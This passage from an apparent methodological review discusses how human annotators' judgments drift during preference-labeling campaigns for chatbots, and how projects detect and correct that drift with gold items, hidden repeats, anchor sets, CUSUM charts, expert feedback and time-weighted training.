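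A decisive experiment would randomly assign annotators to compare outputs from model A only, model B only, or a mixture of models for perhaps six weeks, with the same prompts, guidelines, hours and pay. Carroll and colleagues define influence as a departure from how a person's preferences would have developed without the system, and a fourth group that did no labeling would provide that baseline.

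Everyone would judge the same test set before the six weeks, right after them, and eight weeks later. Most test pairs would present the same content in A's style and in B's style. Some pairs would add a factual error to the A-style version, and others to the B-style version. The software would hide the source of each answer. At the end, annotators would guess the source, to check whether they were reacting to the style or to the chatbot they thought had written the answer.

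Suppose every group initially chooses the A-style version half the time. After six weeks, the A group chooses it 58% of the time and the B group 44%. The effect of exposure is 14 percentage points in favor of the familiar style. If instead the A group falls to 44% and the B group rises to 58%, annotators have grown tired of the style they read. If both groups move to 58%, something other than the assigned style has changed their choices, and comparing them with the group that did no labeling would show whether labeling was responsible. If the 14-point gap shrinks to 4 points over the next eight weeks, it has shrunk by about 14% per week, which gives an estimate of r.

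An experiment would need about 1,560 choices per group, for example from 40 people judging 39 pairs each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50% and 55%. The real number would be higher because choices by the same person are not independent.

The pairs with errors matter most for safety. If the A group has become more willing to choose A-style answers that contain an error, the researchers could point out the error and ask again. Annotators who reverse their choice had missed the error, perhaps because the familiar style made them less careful, while those who keep their choice now give accuracy less weight. To test the last premise, the researchers could train a small chatbot on each group's labels and measure whether the A group's chatbot writes more like model A.

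Companies could run a cheaper test on records they already have. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) predicts that when a new version of a model changes its wording sharply, people's own writing will later change in the same direction, and more so where exposure is greater. If the same holds for judgments, annotators' choices on older items would shift toward the new style after a noticeably different version is introduced, and the annotators who had labeled the most would shift furthest. This would be weaker evidence than an experiment, because the people who label the most may have already liked the chatbot's style.

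## How labeling projects detect and correct drift

The clearest evidence of drift is a different judgment of the same item, so most detection tools involve showing somebody an item again. They differ in who sees the item, when, and what the project compares the answer with.

### What each tool can find

Gold items compare annotators with an agreed answer. If annotators get fewer right in June than in March on equally hard items, the annotators have changed, even if they all changed together. But projects usually pick items whose answer nobody would dispute, and annotators can still get those right after their taste has changed. An annotator who has come to prefer long answers, for example, will still reject a long answer to the wrong question. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that many comparisons have no true label. Easy checks can also miss ordinary lapses. Mou and colleagues describe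 a picture labeler who got 8 of 10 attention checks right, although their accuracy on the other pictures declined in the second half of the session before partly recovering.

Hidden repeats compare an annotator's judgments of the same item at two times, so they need no correct answer and can detect changes of taste. They reveal only what changed between the two showings, and only for annotators who are still working at the second. With ratings, the project team also has to decide how big a difference counts as a change. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests first collecting repeats on clear-cut items, then setting the threshold 1.5 to 2 standard deviations above the average difference on those items. But people probably waver less on clear-cut items, so this threshold may flag ordinary wavering on close ones. Another of the paper's suggestions avoids this problem by counting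 a difference only if it would alter the training signal, for example by reversing which of two outputs wins.

An anchor set is a fixed group of items that every annotator labels in every period. It lets the project track each person over the whole campaign and compare newcomers with the people they replaced. After a few months, however, annotators may recognize the items and repeat their answers from memory. Mixing a different sample of previously labeled items into each new batch reduces this risk, because each item returns only once. It also makes individuals harder to track, since the person who judges an item in June may not have judged it in March.

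With both methods, an old answer can get a lower rating in June only because the answers around it have improved, as happened with Cooper and Yamagishi's speech systems. A project could have annotators judge the anchor set in a separate session that always contains the same items, but they would then know it was a check.

New annotators can also judge old items. If they agree with the March labels and the experienced team no longer does, months of labeling have probably changed the team. If they agree with the team's current judgments instead, expectations may have changed outside the project too, as they seem to have done among first-time voters on Chatbot Arena. The newcomers might also judge differently simply because they are different people, so the project should recruit them the same way it recruited the original team.

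Timestamps and label runs are easy to collect. A burst of very fast answers or a long run of one label may point to inattention, but neither can show that an annotator's standard has changed. In the Setswana project, faster labeling did not explain the fall in agreement. Timestamps are more useful combined with other tools, because they show whether a change was sudden or gradual and whether it coincided with a new model or guideline.

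Agreement tracked by batch will fall if one annotator drifts away from the others, but not if everyone drifts together. Some projects also remove annotations until agreement is high enough. *Leaving, Staying, or Living There?* (2026), a dataset about how long everyday events last, filtered each batch until alpha reached at least 0.6. Agreement calculated after such a filter can't fall below 0.6 even if annotators drift apart, so a project that wants to find drift should calculate agreement before filtering.

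The table assumes that the project records who gave each label and when.

| Tool | Individual drift | Shared drift | Changed criteria | Turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold items | Yes, with many items per person | Yes, if it affects clear-cut items | Rarely, if the answers are obvious | Yes, if newcomers are more or less accurate |
| Hidden repeats | Yes | Yes, from the direction of the changes | Yes, if the project sorts changes by a property such as length | No |
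| Anchor set in every period | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the items differ in the relevant property | Yes |
| Old items in new batches | Only for people who judged them before | Yes | Yes, with enough items | Yes |
| New annotators judging old items | No | Yes, by comparison with the current team | Yes, by the same comparison | Shows how newcomers differ |
| Timestamps and label runs | Hints of inattention | Hints of inattention | No | Only who worked when |
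| Agreement by batch | Yes, if one person moves away from the rest | No | Only if annotators change differently | Yes, if newcomers disagree with the team |

### A worked case: two annotators and an annoying phrase

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (October 2026) combined several of these tools. Two researchers read 1,000 sentences containing the phrase "rather than", from language technology papers of 2019 and 2026, and marked the ones that annoyed them. They worked in two batches on different days, each in a separate random order, without knowing which year a sentence came from. In each batch, 40 sentences from early in an annotator's order reappeared later, giving each person 80 hidden repeats in total.

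The first annotator kept 61 of the 80 labels and the second kept 67. McNemar's test found no clear imbalance between changes into and out of "annoying" for either annotator (p = 1 and p = 0.5). The first annotator labeled 6% of sentences "annoying" in the first fifth and between 8% and 12% after that. The second annotator's rate rose from 5% in the first fifth to 9% in the last. The rate was flat within each batch, and almost all of the rise came from a jump between batches, from 5.6% to 10.0% of the 2026 sentences.

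The repeats could not have detected this jump, because each repeated sentence appeared both times in the same batch. To test for it, the researchers would have needed to repeat sentences from the first batch in the second. Even then, 40 repeats would have included only about three "annoying" labels. The jump is based on roughly 14 sentences in the first batch and 40 in the second, and chance would produce a gap that large about one time in twenty. The second annotator may have adopted a lasting harsher standard, been in a worse mood that day, or been given more irritating sentences.

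The researchers could reasonably conclude that neither annotator drifted much within a batch, and that the second annotator's overall rate depends somewhat on the day. Drift is much less likely to distort their main result, which was a comparison between years. The first annotator found 1.6% of the 2019 sentences and 11.5% of the 2026 sentences annoying, and the second found 0% and 8.3%. Because the order was random, sentences from both years were mixed throughout each batch, so a bad mood in the afternoon would have affected the ratings for both.

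Randomizing the order within batches can't correct for a different mix of sentences between batches, and the second batch had a larger share from 2026. Suppose the year made no difference, but an annotator found 5% of all sentences annoying in the first batch and 10% in the second. The 2019 sentences (148 in the first batch, 100 in the second) would average 7.0%, and the 2026 sentences (about 250 and 400) would average 8.1%. Drift would therefore create a false gap of about one percentage point between the years, far smaller than the gaps the researchers observed. They also recalculated their results for each batch separately and found that the difference between the years was already present in the first batch.

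Random order also gives less protection if annotators change their criteria, since a new dislike might apply mostly to 2026 sentences. The first annotator reported noticing new patterns over time, such as contrasts between abstract near-opposites. This annotator marked nearly the same share of 2026 sentences as annoying in both batches (11.5% and 11.6%), but may have marked different kinds of sentences. In the first batch, 17% of the annoying sentences and 12% of the acceptable ones had "we" as a subject. In the second, it was 41% and 13%. This change could be a coincidence, since the researchers compared ten such sentence patterns. They had also analyzed the first batch before labeling the second, which could have influenced what they noticed.

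The annotators labeled another set of sentences later. In that set, the first annotator's rate for 2026 papers was higher, at 17.9%, and the second annotator's was lower, at 5.0%. The researchers analyzed this set separately because the annotators' judgments might have changed in the meantime.

### How many items it takes

Small changes are expensive to detect. Suppose a project wants an 80% chance of noticing that accuracy on gold items has fallen from p₁ to p₂, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of gold items it needs in each period is approximately

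n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For a fall from 85% to 80%, this is 7.85 × (0.1275 + 0.16) / 0.0025, or about 900.

| Accuracy falls from 85% to | Gold items needed per period |
|---|---|
| 83% | 5,300 |
| 80% | 900 |
| 75% | 250 |
| 65% | 70 |

If one comparison in ten is a gold item, 900 gold items require 9,000 comparisons. An annotator who does 50 a day would need 180 working days for a single period. A project can therefore expect to catch only large lapses by an individual annotator.

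Pooling annotators' results makes smaller changes detectable. Forty-five annotators who each label 20 gold items also supply 900 items. The pooled figure shows whether the group has changed on average, but it does not change if half the annotators improve by five points and the other half get worse by five. Answers from one person also tend to resemble each other. If that correlation is 0.05 and different people work in each period, the project needs almost twice as many items as it would if the answers were independent (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95).

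Drift is easier to detect when the same people label the same items in both periods, because differences between people and between items then cancel out. To detect a net fall of five percentage points in accuracy, a project needs about 310 repeated items if 10% of the answers change between correct and wrong, but about 780 if 25% do. Researchers have found inconsistency close to 25% in judgments of offensiveness or preference, so repeating items does little to reduce the number needed for such subjective judgments.

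A hierarchical model is a compromise between pooling all annotators and testing each one separately. It estimates the average trend and how much individuals depart from it, and pulls the estimates for annotators with few items toward the average. Palermo's analysis of school tests used such a model, but it had about 485 gold items per rater.

Projects that check every week can also let small shortfalls accumulate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) describes a chart for this, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which comes from industrial quality control. For gold accuracy, the running total of shortfalls S in week i is

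S(i) = max(0, S(i − 1) + target − k − accuracy(i)).

The allowance k, often half a standard deviation, keeps ordinary variation from accumulating in S, and the project investigates when S passes a threshold h. With 100 gold items a week and a target of 85%, the standard deviation of weekly accuracy is about 3.6 points, so k is 1.8. If accuracy drops to 80%, S grows by about 3.2 points a week and passes a threshold of four standard deviations (14.3 points) around the fifth week. Detecting the drop therefore takes about 500 gold items instead of 900 per period, partly because the chart treats the 85% target as known exactly. A lower threshold would detect the drop sooner but produce more false alarms.

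### Retraining and expert feedback

Once a project has found drift, it can try to bring the annotators back to the old standard. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a long-running test of American school students, has its current scorers grade some responses that earlier scorers graded in a previous assessment. According to its 2009 page *t statistics*, NAEP then divides the average difference between the new and old scores by its standard error. If the result is below −1.5 or above 1.5, scoring stops until the trainer and the supervisor have a plan, which usually means discussing examples or retraining. For instance, if 100 old essays now score 0.08 points higher on average and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 and the result is 1.6, so scoring stops. NAEP accepts that this rule will stop scoring unnecessarily in about 15% of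 large checks.

The rule detects a shared shift because it accounts for direction. It doesn't distinguish drift in the same scorers from a change of scorers, but either would distort a comparison between years. A second check, in NAEP's *Reliability Statistics for Items Rescored for Current-Year Rater Consistency*, requires agreement with the old scores to stay within 8 or 10 percent of the agreement between scorers in the earlier assessment, depending on the length of the scale.

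Some recent AI projects correct annotators continuously. For *Aegis2.0* (2025), a safety dataset, project leads rechecked at least 15% of items two or three times a week and sent annotators corrections with short explanations. Annotators then had at least one full workday between batches to revise their own labels. These revisions should make the labels more uniform, but they also erase the evidence of drift unless the project keeps the original labels. *MultiWorldBench* (2026), a test of video models, had a stricter rule: organizers inspected 20% of each batch and gave the whole batch to another annotator if more than 10% of the inspected labels were wrong.

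*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on feedback. The study followed two teams as they looked for 22 persuasion techniques in memes. Two annotators labeled each meme separately, then agreed on joint labels with a third person, the consolidator. Every week an expert relabeled 100 of these memes and met with the team to discuss its errors. The expert checked 1,360 memes from the larger team and 301 from the smaller one.

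Agreement between annotators was a poor guide to correctness, because its correlation with how well they matched the expert was low and not statistically significant. The discussions seem to have helped more. Individual annotators' average agreement with the expert was κ = 0.13 to 0.38, depending on the week, while the joint versions reached 0.46 to 0.61.

Feedback reduced labels for absent techniques more than it reduced missed techniques. The expert found 1,102 techniques that the teams had missed, 706 labels for techniques that were not there, and 193 cases where a team had marked the right passage but named the wrong technique. Labels for absent techniques came in bursts, for example in weeks 3 and 7, and fell quickly after the feedback sessions. Missed techniques stayed common throughout. Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators add wrong labels because they misunderstand a definition,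 which an explanation can fix, but miss techniques for reasons such as overload and wandering attention. For a chatbot project, persistent misses would be worse than persistent wrong labels, because training does not penalize errors that annotators overlook.

The larger team made significantly fewer errors over weeks 2 to 13 than in week 1, before it had received any feedback. Practice could explain part of this improvement, because there was no team without feedback to compare against. The quick drops in errors after bad weeks are also weak evidence that feedback helped, because an unusually bad week is usually followed by a better one anyway.

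Expert time is expensive, so Bassi and colleagues also modeled when the expert should step in. Annotators start with an error rate p. If the expert finds Z errors and discusses them, the rate falls to

p / (1 + bZ),

where b measures how much annotators learn from each error. Every undetected error has a cost, and so does every check. The best schedule minimizes the expected total. With the values they chose, a team that gets 80% of its decisions wrong should work for 294 decisions, about 80 memes, before the expert checks the next 362. The expert would find about 290 errors, and the rate would fall to 71%. The model put the cost of the best schedule at 4,716, compared with 5,469 for the regular weekly checks. Bassi and colleagues warn against taking this saving literally.

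Error rates in this model can only go down, which is an important limitation for modeling drift. In the real project, they jumped at the seventh and eleventh checks. A schedule for a long campaign would need a term for annotators getting worse between checks, and the project would have to estimate that term from the same repeats and gold items that it is trying to reduce.

Feedback also moves annotators' judgments toward the expert's. If the expert's standard drifts, the team may follow, and their agreement with the expert will then keep rising despite the drift. The expert should therefore judge hidden repeats as well.

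### Correcting the labels afterwards

A project can also adjust the labels without trying to change how annotators judge. The many-facet Rasch model estimates each rater's strictness and corrects the ratings for it, and repeated ratings of an unchanged control item can show how much ratings have shifted overall. Both methods work better on ratings than on comparisons, where a rater's strictness has already canceled out.

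A simpler method fits a separate constant for each reviewer, known as a fixed effect, so that any trend has to come from changes within the same reviewer's scores. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) uses this method on reviews of conversations with AI agents and reports that scores for conversation structure rose by 0.111 standard deviations a month. This rise can't come from lenient reviewers replacing strict ones, but fixed effects alone can't show whether the agents improved or the reviewers all became more lenient.

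An older line of work follows each worker's accuracy over time. Jung, Park and Lease (2014), in *Predicting Next Label Quality*, give the example of two workers who each got 5 of 10 items right. One alternated between right and wrong, while the other started with four errors and finished with four correct answers. Their model links a worker's hidden skill x at each item to the skill at the one before:

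x(t) = c + φ·x(t − 1) + random error.

The probability that an annotator's label is correct is σ(x(t)), where x(t) is the annotator's skill at time t. A high φ means that good and bad spells persist, and c pulls the skill up or down. A project can use such a model to decide whose next label to trust, but the model needs known correct answers, so it is unsuitable for matters of taste.

When taste itself has changed, a project can give old preference data less weight. Son and colleagues do this in direct preference optimization, a method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. A comparison from time t gets the weight

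γ^(T − t − 1),

where T is the present and γ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a project collects equally many comparisons every week for 26 weeks, and annotators always prefer the shorter answer for the first 13 weeks and always the longer one for the last 13. The table shows how much of the total weight then supports the current preference, and how many equally weighted weeks would give an equally precise estimate.

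| γ | Weight on the current preference | Equivalent weeks of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no down-weighting) | 50% | 26 |
| 0.95 | 66% | 23 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 9 |

Fast forgetting therefore follows a change closely but throws away most of the data. In Son and colleagues' simulations, their method clearly beat the standard one when preferences drifted and matched it when they did not. Their method needs a date for every comparison. In a real campaign, it would also give less weight to all judgments of earlier chatbot versions, including those that nobody has reconsidered.

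*PEARL* (2026) tries to avoid this waste by forgetting selectively when only some people have changed. In one of its simulations, 75% of users changed rapidly over three rounds and then settled. All the methods lost reward during the change, but by the tenth round PEARL was 3.6 points ahead of a simpler method that did no exploring. *PEARL* excludes drift that continues at a steady rate as unrealistic. Such drift may be unrealistic for a user's interests, but voters on Chatbot Arena grew harsher for 15 months.

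A reward model could also infer what people want now from a few recent comparisons in its input, without retraining. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that adding response times can recover the right reward when choices alone would leave it ambiguous. A quick choice generally suggests a strong preference. But over a long campaign, annotators also speed up through practice or boredom, and a model that ignores this could overestimate how strong their preferences are.

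### Correcting a change of mind

Each of these corrections can remove an improvement. If annotators learn over three months to distrust medical answers that cite no source, their new judgments will be marked as errors on older gold items, a recalibration session will teach them to be more trusting again, and a control item will make the change look like extra strictness that should be subtracted. Down-weighting old data would keep this improvement, but it would also give more weight to labels from tired annotators who have stopped checking doses. Son and colleagues state that they treat present preferences as the most important.

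A project can reduce both risks by finding out why labels changed before correcting them, for instance by asking annotators for their reasons. Keswani and colleagues recommend this. They asked participants who finished all five sessions to rank the patients' features by importance and describe their strategy, so they could compare the responses with the weights they had estimated from participants' choices. A sudden rise in reasons such as "no source" would be easier to interpret than a shift in the winning answers.

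If the designers accept the new standard, they can add it to the guidelines with a date and relabel a sample of the old items. If they reject it, they can retrain the annotators but should still keep the original labels, in case the new standard later proves better.

### What preference-data projects disclose

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists annotator drift among the common sources of error in preference data and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. It is hard to know whether AI companies follow this advice. In *Preference Data*, Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of RLHF and writes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

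NVIDIA has published more than most about its labeling. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 comparisons by more than 6,400 annotators, with three to five judgments of each pair. The team kept the three judgments that agreed best and dropped the pair if even those were far apart. The weighted kappa of 0.89 was calculated after this filtering, so it would not reveal a minority of annotators who had drifted. The paper's account of data collection doesn't mention repeated judgments by the same person, but annotators wrote a reason of 10 to 50 words for every choice, which could help to trace changes in their criteria. One vendor's annotators mostly gave clear preferences, while the other's hedged more often. This might reflect a difference between the workforces, or one vendor might have had easier prompts.

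Other dataset papers describe checks at the start of the work. For *HPSv3* (2025), a collection of image preferences, annotators had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs before they could begin. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that 9.4% of the tasks in the training phase were attention tests. A group of 500 annotators could start the main phase only after passing at least 85% of its tests, and annotators then wrote reasons for 28% of their choices. These entry tests show that annotators understood the task at the start, but they can't detect later changes in how the same people judged.

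*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) relabeled a human-verified gold set with several annotation methods and reported how often each method matched the original human labels. If the original annotators had relabeled the same set months later, the comparison would have measured drift, at least for those still available.

Ghafouri and colleagues noted that common preference datasets lack repeat judgments. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports some, but its gap of three days is too short to show how judgments change over a campaign of several months.

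Companies may well run repeats and anchor sets without publishing the results, so the absence of these checks from their papers isn't evidence that nobody runs them. Without those results, outsiders can audit a finished chatbot's answers, as Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose, but to find out whether its annotators' judgments changed, they would need a date, an anonymous annotator code and a guideline version for each label, along with some items that the same people judged twice.
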